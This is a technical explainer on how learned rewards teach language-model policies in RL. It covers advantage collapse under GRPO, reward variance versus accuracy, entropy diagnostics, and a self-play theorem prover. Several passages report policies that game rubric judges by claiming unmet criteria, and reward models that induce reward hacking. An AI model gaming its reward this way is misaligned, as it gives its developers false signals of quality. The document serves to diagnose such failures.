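# Entropy and reward signals as checks on whether a learned reward still teaches the policy

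## How a learned reward teaches a policy, and how it can stop

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it on language models that can already write fluently, to make them more helpful or better at a particular kind of task. The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all the outputs it could write, and training shifts probability from some of those outputs to others.

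A fixed program can sometimes supply the score, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. No such program can tell whether an essay is good or medical advice is sound, so developers use a learned reward, which is a score that another model produces. That model may be a reward model, trained on human choices between pairs of answers, or a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a list of criteria called a rubric.

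People who run such training usually watch the mean reward, the average score of recent outputs. The mean alone is a poor guide because it can be near its maximum when the policy has learned the task, when the scores no longer separate good outputs from bad ones, or when they favour the bad ones. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's rewards came from programs, so the problem also occurs without a learned reward, though a learned reward has more ways to go wrong. Two other quantities help to catch it: how much the scores differ among outputs to the same prompt, and how varied the outputs are.

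### One training step

The policy randomly samples several outputs for each prompt, commonly eight or sixteen. These outputs form a rollout group. The learned reward scores each output, and the training algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the output scored than some baseline. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. The loop repeats with new prompts.

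The rule for the last step is the policy gradient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it for long sequences of actions. When the whole output counts as one action, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ for the expected reward, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability of that output. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move that way, and its sign decides between forwards and backwards.

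The expected reward on one prompt is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ over outputs that the policy samples. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing this average, because $\sum_y \pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\sum_y\pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. For the same reason, if every output to a prompt receives the same score, the gradient is zero, whether the score is 0.1 or 0.98.

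Methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced and which many later projects use, takes it from the rollout group. For $G$ outputs with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_j r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j (r_j-\mu)^2}$$

The older method Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a value critic, a second network that predicts how much reward the policy will go on to obtain from a given point in the text. A value critic is easily confused with a reward model because both map text to a number. The reward model scores a finished output, and that score defines what the policy should aim for. The value critic predicts the score that the current policy will get. Lambert explains that the critic's training targets come from the policy's own recent outputs and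 change as the policy changes. A faulty reward model steers the policy towards the wrong outputs, whereas a faulty value critic used purely as a baseline mostly adds noise. A value critic does not solve the problem of a constant reward. If every output scores 0.98, the critic learns to predict 0.98, and the difference between the reward and the prediction is again zero.

### Four scores of 0.98

Suppose a judge scores four answers to one prompt and gives each 0.98. The mean is nearly perfect, but every deviation from it is zero, and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, named this condition advantage collapse and pointed out that loss and accuracy curves can look stable throughout. The parameters may still change a little,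 because many set-ups penalize drift from the starting model, but the reward contributes nothing to that change.

Now let the scores be 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The mean is still 0.98, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0002/4}\approx 0.0071$, and the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores.

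If the code divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root, the extreme advantages shrink from ±1.41 to ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) writes the formula with a floor under the standard deviation, and a floor of 0.1 would cut them to ±0.1. With either choice, the judge might still rank the four answers differently if it graded them again. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a judge can give the same answer different scores when only its presentation changes. If those differences are around 0.01, the advantages of ±1.41 are largely due to grading noise, and some will have the wrong sign.

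*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise, $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every prompt the same total weight, so a prompt whose answers hardly differ in quality contributes mostly magnified noise. Consistent with this, when a reward model gave the scores, dropping the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. Dropping it made little difference on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong checker, where the scores carry no noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a compatible proof that, under GRPO's normalisation, a lower bound on the error of a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's scores.

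Right-or-wrong rewards behave more gently, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out. If $k$ of $G$ outputs are correct, the update from that prompt equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that make the correct and the incorrect outputs more likely. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. With eight outputs it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when one answer is wrong and zero when all agree. A small spread here means that few outputs dissent, never that a judge wavered in the second decimal place. What does grow is the chance of a unanimous group, $p^G+(1-p)^G$ for a policy that succeeds with probability $p$. At $p=0.95$ and eight samples it is 66 per cent; at $p=0.99$ it is 92 per cent.

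Unanimous groups are common. He et al. measured rates of 28 to 45 per cent in their mathematics runs. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a GRPO run of 16,882 steps in which 58.8 per cent of the steps had groups with no spread, and the share rose from 53.6 per cent early on to 61.8 per cent late. Such figures also include groups in which every answer is wrong, so a high rate does not by itself mean that the policy has become good.

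### Spread across a batch and spread within a group

A training log that reports the standard deviation of all rewards in a batch can miss the problem entirely. The law of total variance shows why:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\big)$$

The first term is the average variance among outputs to the same prompt. The second is the variance of the average score from prompt to prompt. A group-relative advantage uses only differences inside a group, so the second term adds nothing to learning. Suppose a judge scores four outputs for each of ten prompts, giving 1.0 to every output on five prompts and 0.8 to every output on the other five. All ten groups have zero spread, so the reward does not change the policy. The batch still has a mean of 0.9 and a healthy-looking standard deviation of 0.1, but only because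 some prompts are harder than others.

Which variance term is useful depends on what the policy outputs. *p1* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a policy that writes system prompts, the standing instructions for another model. There, the variance among system prompts is useful because it distinguishes the policy's outputs from one another, and the variance among the other model's responses is noise.

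Training libraries already record the relevant quantities under different names. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average standard deviation within reward groups and a separate log for each reward function. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* adds the share of groups whose standard deviation is exactly zero. Both metrics are useful because the average can hide groups at zero. Nine groups at zero and one at 0.5 average 0.05, as do ten groups at 0.05 each, but the first batch wastes nine tenths of its prompts. According to the verl-omni page, a share of zero-deviation groups that stays above about 0.5 is a sign of saturation or badly chosen difficulty, and the average standard deviation is expected to decline before that share jumps.

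*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which trained reasoning models to give shorter answers, offers some support for that threshold. In its collapsing runs, the zero-spread share passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 0.35. He and colleagues found that the early rate explained 62 per cent of the variation in final accuracy across 245 configurations. Those configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, so part of the relation may reflect how hard the task was for each model. A learned reward calls for more caution than either result suggests, because He and colleagues count a group as collapsed only when its standard deviation is below one millionth. The group with scores from 0.97 to 0.99 would not count as collapsed, even though its spread includes noise.

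### Policy entropy

Entropy describes the policy and makes no reference to any score. Over whole outputs, its definition in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

If a policy picks among four outputs with equal probability, its entropy is $\log 4\approx1.39$. If it picks one of them 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, its entropy is 0.17. A policy that always writes the same thing has zero entropy. There are too many possible texts to sum over, so training code usually computes the same expression for the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) and averages over the tokens. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the per-token expression.

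In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy closely followed the diversity of the model's answers during training. It was a much less useful measure of performance. Its rank correlation with average score was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and weak on most of the mathematics tests. A run in which they held entropy near its starting level kept improving and finished with better performance than the run in which entropy collapsed. A fall in entropy is therefore evidence that the outputs are becoming more alike, but not that this change is good or bad. Token entropy also counts differences in wording, so a policy that phrases one mistaken argument in twenty ways can have quite high entropy.

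### Four states behind a high mean

The policy may have mastered the task. All eight answers are right, the scorer correctly marks them right, and there is little left to learn from that prompt. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2,147 mathematics problems that it already solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary training raised its average benchmark score only from 40.6 to 40.7 per cent. Training on the same problems raised the score to 44.5 per cent when the model had to continue from the opening of one of its own rare wrong solutions. A model that has mastered problems to this degree still has some failures that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected problems on which all eight sampled answers were correct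 and found similar results, except that standard GRPO still raised the larger of their two models from 35.8 to 38.7. Adding deliberately wrong solutions to each group raised it to 41.2.

Both papers call such problems saturated, even though the checker has made no errors on them. Saturation of a learned reward can be worse, because nearly all outputs may receive the top score while still differing in quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 steps of training against a rubric, all eight responses earned full rubric credit in 41.2 per cent of groups. Many responses in that run claimed to meet the rubric but left out the derivation it required, and the judge could reward them for the claim. The policy still had much to learn, but the rubric score gave it no training signal in those groups.

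A third possibility is that the policy has stopped varying. Even a perfectly discerning judge gives equal scores to eight copies of one answer. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), on agents that operate phone apps, plots each group's mean reward against its spread. Before training, the groups are scattered over a wide range. Afterwards, they cluster in the low-spread region, most densely where the mean is close to 1, which the paper attributes to a nearly deterministic policy. The repeated answer only has to score well enough that no other answer appears in the sample, so it may not be the best one available.

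In the remaining state, which is the most dangerous, the reward separates outputs, the advantages are large, and the policy learns quickly, but the reward favours the wrong outputs. No statistic computed from the reward itself can detect this. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) assumes that a policy's score on its own training rubric will rise, so it has two judges from other model families grade the answers without seeing the rubric. This is a sensible precaution, but judges from different families can still share a weakness, such as favouring confident prose.

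| State | Spread within groups | Policy entropy | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task mastered | Near zero | Low or high | High |
| Reward saturated | Near zero | Often still high | Uneven from output to output |
| Policy has stopped varying | Near zero | Low | Uniform, good or bad |
| Reward favours the wrong outputs | Often healthy | Low or high | Flat or falling as the reward rises |

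The states overlap. The rubric run in *OPD Before RL* had a saturated reward on many prompts and also rewarded empty claims. A policy that has found a trick that increases its reward may then repeat it until its entropy collapses.

### Scorer or policy: the rescoring test

Three rows of the table have the same entry for spread, so a near-zero value in the log is not enough to identify which state a run is in. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows learning. They define this variance, for a given policy, prompt and reward model, as the variance of the model's scores over outputs that the policy is likely to write. A change in either the policy or the reward model can therefore lower it. Even a frozen judge, such as the Guide that grades generated problems in self-guided self-play, can produce ever narrower scores because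 the outputs it receives have changed.

Developers can tell the two causes apart by having the scorer grade a fixed set of outputs of plainly different quality. They collect this set before or during the run, taking some outputs from early and late versions of the policy, some from other models, and a few with deliberate errors. If the scorer gives a blank page, a wrong answer and a good answer 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98, the scorer is at fault, and more variety in the policy would not help. If it gives them 0.05, 0.40 and 0.98, it can still tell such outputs apart, and the problem is more likely to be in what the policy now writes. Low entropy then suggests that the policy is repeating itself. If entropy is still high, the current outputs may all be good, or they may differ in ways this scorer does not detect, so a second scorer or a human reader has to look at them. Undetected differences are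 easy to overlook because a scorer can do well on old outputs and badly on a new kind that training has since produced.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), on training an image model to show clothes on a person, shows why a fixed set of images is useful for checking a judge. The judge marked 14 per cent of rubric items as failed in steps 6 to 19, 3 per cent at the reward's peak around step 40, and 19 per cent by the end. The paper concludes that the judge gave different verdicts on outputs of similar quality. That may well be right, but the judge was grading new images each time. Regrading one stored batch at each point would have separated a change in the verdicts from a change in the images.

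Developers have used versions of the test to choose a reward. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates interactive teaching pages, reports that without a description of what each score means, its judge's scores drifted upwards until they clustered near the top of the scale. Its developers compared judge prompts by the distribution of scores they produced on a held-out set of pages, not by how well the prompts read. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training large models for specialist use, screens judges on a fixed sample of prompts and compares the spread of scores between different outputs with the variation around a single output's expected score. The example of 0.97 to 0.99 lacked this second measurement. A spread of 0.01 between outputs is informative if repeated gradings of the same output agree to within 0.001, but not if they vary by 0.02.

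The *Thomson* report states that its screen does not establish whether a reward matches what experts prefer. A judge that reliably ranks the longest answer first would pass easily. The fixed set can also catch that problem, but only if someone has graded it independently. In *CogEvol*, people who could not see the judge's scores rated 128 pages. For each of eight prompts, they rated eight outputs from a small model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and eight from a large model that wrote stronger pages.

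## A theorem on reward variance: an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by a group at Princeton, shows with proofs and experiments that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still improve a policy more slowly than one that gets many pairs wrong. Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which also affects how fast the policy improves.

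### Ranking and separation

For a prompt $x$, a reward model $r$, a ground-truth reward $r_G$ and some distribution $D$ of output pairs, accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=\Pr_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]$$

Pairs can also express reward variance, but here both outputs must come from the policy:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(r\mid x)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

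Accuracy uses only the sign of each difference. Reward variance depends on its size and on how often the policy writes the two outputs.

Suppose four answers have true quality 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, so it ranks all six pairs correctly. If the policy writes the four answers equally often, the variance of A's scores is about 0.000001. Reward model B scores the same answers 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 1. It reverses the order of the three weaker answers and so ranks only half of the pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is 0.157, and it scores the best answer far above the others.

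Now suppose the policy writes the weakest answer 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent. B's variance falls to 0.007, although its scores and its accuracy on these six pairs do not change.

### From a narrow spread to a small gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved that a narrow spread of scores limits how strongly a prompt can change the policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1,

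$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,J\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs and $L$ is the output length in tokens. $J$ is a limit on how much a small change in the parameters can alter the raw scores behind the model's next-token probabilities. The expected reward does not appear on the right, so the gradient vanishes as readily at a poor average score as at a good one.

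The proof picks a cut-off distance $c$ from the mean reward. Outputs that score within $c$ of the mean contribute at most $2LJc$ to the gradient, because the gradient depends on their rewards only through their distance from the mean. Outputs further away can each contribute more, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, and together they contribute at most $4LJ\sigma^2/c^2$. Setting $c=\sigma^{2/3}$ makes these limits $2LJ\sigma^{2/3}$ and $4LJ\sigma^{2/3}$, which add up to the bound.

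Adam, the usual optimiser, does not remove the problem, because the bound applies to each prompt separately. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with almost no spread in its rewards still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. PPO has the same problem, since the same limit holds at the start of each of its iterations.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, they found many prompts with a low reward and almost no spread in reward. On one of the three, the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, they compared each prompt's initial reward standard deviation with the later change in its mean reward. The correlation was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training on correct answers. Poor exploration could also explain this, because a policy that never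 samples a good answer cannot learn from one. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient over all of them. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on examples with a small initial reward spread, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

Raising entropy did not fix the problem on NarrativeQA. Ordinary training reached a reward of 0.101, while training with an entropy bonus reached between 0.011 and 0.080, depending on the bonus's strength. Higher sampling temperatures and learning rates did no better. An entropy bonus makes outputs more varied, but the space of possible texts is so large that few of the added variations earn a better score. Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537, and most of that gain remained when the supervised phase used only 1 per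 cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the steps.

### From a small gradient to a long wait

A small gradient at the start does not by itself make training slow, because the gradient might grow within a few steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* rules this out. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$, where time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Then

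$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{L^2J^2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}(r\mid x')\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, the average is over all training prompts, and $J$ is now the largest value reached up to $t_\gamma$. The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and on the strength of the KL penalty, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

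The proof begins with the gradient bound, extended to include the KL penalty. Variance changes only as the policy changes, and the gradient limits how fast the policy changes, so the variance grows at a rate of at most a multiple of $\operatorname{Var}^{4/3}$. Solving this inequality shows that a small variance stays small for a time proportional to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$. During that time the parameters move only a short distance, so the expected value of any bounded reward barely changes. The bound therefore covers the ground-truth reward as well as the learned one.

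The bound is too loose to predict how long a run will take. For outputs of up to 512 tokens, a reward increase of 0.1 and a weak KL penalty, $C/L^2$ is about five billionths, so the true time may be far longer than the bound. A bound ten times higher also does not prove that training takes ten times as long.

The exponent also depends partly on the method of proof. For tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every output, the paper derives an exponent of −1/2, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound about 32-fold. A simpler estimate gives the same exponent for any policy. The gradient is the average of $(r-V)\nabla\log\pi$. The first factor has an average size of at most $\sigma$ and the second has length at most $2LJ$, so the gradient has length at most $2LJ\sigma$. For small $\sigma$, this is well below $6LJ\sigma^{2/3}$, and the rest of the proof still works.

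### A perfect ranking with almost no separation

The paper's main result follows from the fact that a reward model can have any variance at any accuracy. For any tabular initial policy, the paper constructs two reward models. One ranks every pair correctly, but all its scores lie within a band of width $1/T$. With this model, the time until the ground-truth reward rises by $\gamma$ is at least proportional to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The band can be anywhere on the scale, such as between 0.980 and 0.981.

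The inaccurate model gives the top score to a single good output and scores the rest near zero, in the wrong order. With $N$ possible outputs, its accuracy is at most $2/N$, or 0.2 per cent for a thousand outputs. Yet training the policy takes time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of the good output.

This result is only limited evidence against accuracy. The inaccurate model is right about the one output that matters, but in practice an inaccurate reward model may not be. A time of $1/p$ is shorter by comparison but can still be long, because a language model may give any particular long answer a tiny probability. The full theorem shows that fast and slow reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, so accuracy does not itself slow training. Accuracy is sufficient when a developer skips training and uses the reward model to pick the best of several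 finished outputs, since only their order then matters.

A companion theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Take two good outputs, P and Q. One reward model gives 1 to P and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for Q. A policy that often produces P and almost never produces Q learns quickly from the P-reward but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the Q-reward. The result reverses for a policy that often produces Q and almost never produces P. The proof compares policies with the same initial ground-truth reward, so a difference in starting quality cannot explain the gap.

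### Experiments with a simulated ground truth

Language models are not tabular, and developers estimate their gradients from samples, so the Princeton researchers also ran ordinary training. The initial policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after supervised training on instructions. Because human grading is expensive, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. The researchers trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The five differed in the share of prompts for which the policy itself wrote the pair of answers, from 0 to 100 per cent, with the remaining pairs taken from the dataset.

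A sixth, artificial reward multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This kept every ranking but removed nearly all separation between scores on those prompts.

To compare variances fairly, the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts, which sets the total variance to 1. By the law of total variance, each variance in the table is roughly the share of the total that lies within prompts, where a policy can learn from it.

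| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Artificial: perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

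They trained the policy for six epochs with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each output's score with the average score of the others in its group. They used two outputs per prompt, so each output's advantage is its score minus the other's.

The artificial reward raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, the rise in ground-truth reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with initial variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation does not establish a general rule, because there were only six models and one was built to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

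In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the ground-truth reward more than training on ArmoRM itself did, perhaps because, as the table shows, only about a quarter of ArmoRM's variance lay within prompts, against 63 per cent for the reward model trained on the policy's own outputs. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a learned reward, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. High variance made the early improvement faster, while accuracy helped determine how long the improvement lasted.

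The dataset column would have been a poor guide for choosing among the five trained models. The model trained on none of the policy's outputs scored highest in that column, at 0.762, but had the lowest accuracy on the policy's outputs and the lowest variance. The paper reports that models of this kind taught the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while true quality falls.

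In a further experiment, the researchers paired four public reward models with several policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. No reward model was best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, but had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, without a matching rise in the ground-truth reward. A developer who looked only at the reward model's rising mean and high variance would have chosen it.

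### What carries over to the middle of a run

The time bound uses the variance at the initial policy, but a developer usually reads the log thousands of steps later. The gradient bound from 2023 still applies then, because it holds for any parameters. If the true spread of rewards on a prompt is close to zero at step 5,000, the reward on that prompt has almost no effect on the policy at that step.

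The forecast needs more care. One can restart the theorem's clock at any step, since its idealised training process has no memory, but the relevant variance is then that of the penalised reward:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At the start of training, the policy is identical to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the logarithm is zero and the penalised reward has the same variance as the plain one. Later the two variances can differ a lot. With $\lambda=0.05$, the value in the Princeton experiments, an output that training has made 22,000 times more likely has 0.5 subtracted from its reward, so two outputs with identical scores can differ by half a point in the quantity that training maximises. The policy may therefore still be changing when the learned reward is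 flat, perhaps moving back towards its starting point. Without a KL penalty, the restarted bound depends only on the plain variance.

The bound also averages the reward variance over all training prompts. Unlike a tabular policy, a language model shares its parameters among prompts, so it can still improve on a prompt with zero variance through what it learns on others. Zero variance on one prompt is weak evidence of a stalled run, and a low average over the whole training set is much stronger evidence.

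Finally, the theory uses the variance over all outputs the policy might write, but a log contains only a few samples. If one output in a thousand earns a higher score and the rest score the same, a group of eight will contain only the lower-scoring outputs more than 99 per cent of the time. The measured variance will then be zero, although the true variance is small but positive. Larger groups would eventually include the higher-scoring output.

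### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

RLOO keeps the size of score differences, whereas GRPO divides it out. Under GRPO, the artificial reward would therefore lose its handicap and produce practically the same advantages as ArmoRM. In a group of two, the better-scoring output gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however close their scores are, so the update depends only on their ranking. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs then matters more than the theorem suggests.

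Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, a narrow but non-zero spread does not imply small updates. The division also magnifies grading noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* raises a related objection to multiplying all rewards by a constant. When the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and scaling magnifies that noise. In the paper's preliminary experiments, such scaling did not change the trends.

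*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, gives a bound in the opposite direction. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. The paper extends the analysis to GRPO and uses variance to select training prompts. However, a policy can improve on a learned reward without improving in quality, and RM-Gemma-2B had plenty of reward variance.

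### When lower variance reaches the best output sooner

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, identified a kind of stall that initial variance does not predict. In their example, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1, and the mediocre output starts out much likelier than the best. In the simplest version of their model, the raw score behind an output's probability grows at the rate

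$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $V$ is the current expected reward. A common output with a moderate advantage can therefore outgrow a rare one with a larger advantage. When they trained on the true reward, the policy put nearly all its probability on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. When they wrongly scored that output −1, the policy went straight to the best one. They proved that the difference in time can be arbitrarily large if the best output starts out rare enough.

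The altered reward teaches faster despite its lower initial variance. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1 per cent for the best output, 10 per cent for the mediocre one and 89 per cent for the rest, the variance is 0.32 under the true reward and 0.04 under the altered one. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which bounds the time to a first rise in reward of a given size. The true reward produces a quick first rise, up to about 0.8. On that plateau, the logged mean reward is fairly high, with almost no spread and low entropy, much as it would be for a policy that had mastered the task.

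The same problem can occur with GRPO. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once and gave half a point for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one, but it could learn both when rewarded only for satisfying both. In some cases, partial credit worked better.

They also tried to improve accuracy as a measure. Their version ignores a ranking error if every output that should have ranked lower has a score below the policy's current average, because such outputs rarely become more probable. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted this gain much better than accuracy on RewardBench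 2, a public benchmark.

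## Self-play with a Guide: a steady score beside a changing policy

The theorem on reward variance covers one reward and one policy. In self-play, two models train together, one writing problems and the other trying to solve them, and the reward for writing a problem depends on how the solving goes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) added a frozen judge, called the Guide, to score the problems. The average score it gave was high at the start and stayed there. The system did worse when the Guide was removed, even though such a steady score looks like a saturated reward that is no longer useful for training.

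### One prover in three roles

Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) proves theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every proof. The Solver writes proofs. The Conjecturer reads a target theorem that the Solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one for practice. The Guide scores how relevant the new theorem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a prover with 7 billion parameters. Training updates the Solver and the Conjecturer separately and keeps the Guide fixed. The base model gave a readable score only 54.7 per cent of the time, so the researchers fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples before the run. This raised the rate above 99 per cent.

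There are 3,323 target theorems. In each round, the Conjecturer writes one practice problem for every unsolved target, and the Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every practice problem. The Solver then trains only on its correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, a rule Bailey and colleagues call REINFORCE$^{1/2}$. After 6.3 million generations, the Solver had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each.

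The Guide is there because problem-writing models tend to drift. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe this drift in two earlier provers. STP's developers had to filter out inelegant statements, and Minimo's Conjecturer wrote longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones. Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a self-play prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. But they add that these theorems may all be closely related, such as ever longer pieces of arithmetic, so a rising count of solved problems is a poor measure of progress.

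### How the two scores combine

Let $s$ be the share of the eight attempts at a practice problem that Lean accepts. The solve reward is

$$R_{\text{solve}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch}\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so a problem earns most when the Solver can prove it, but only just. The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the problem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Otherwise

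$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\;\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

The maximum is 8. An irrelevant problem with a simple conclusion and no spare premises still gets 3, so the Guide marks irrelevance down but reserves its automatic zero for complicated conclusions. The Conjecturer's reward is the product

$$R_{\text{synth}}=R_{\text{solve}}\cdot R_{\text{guide}}$$

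which the training code rescales within each batch so that the lowest reward becomes 0 and the highest 1:

$$\hat r_i=\frac{r_i-\min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j-\min_j r_j}$$

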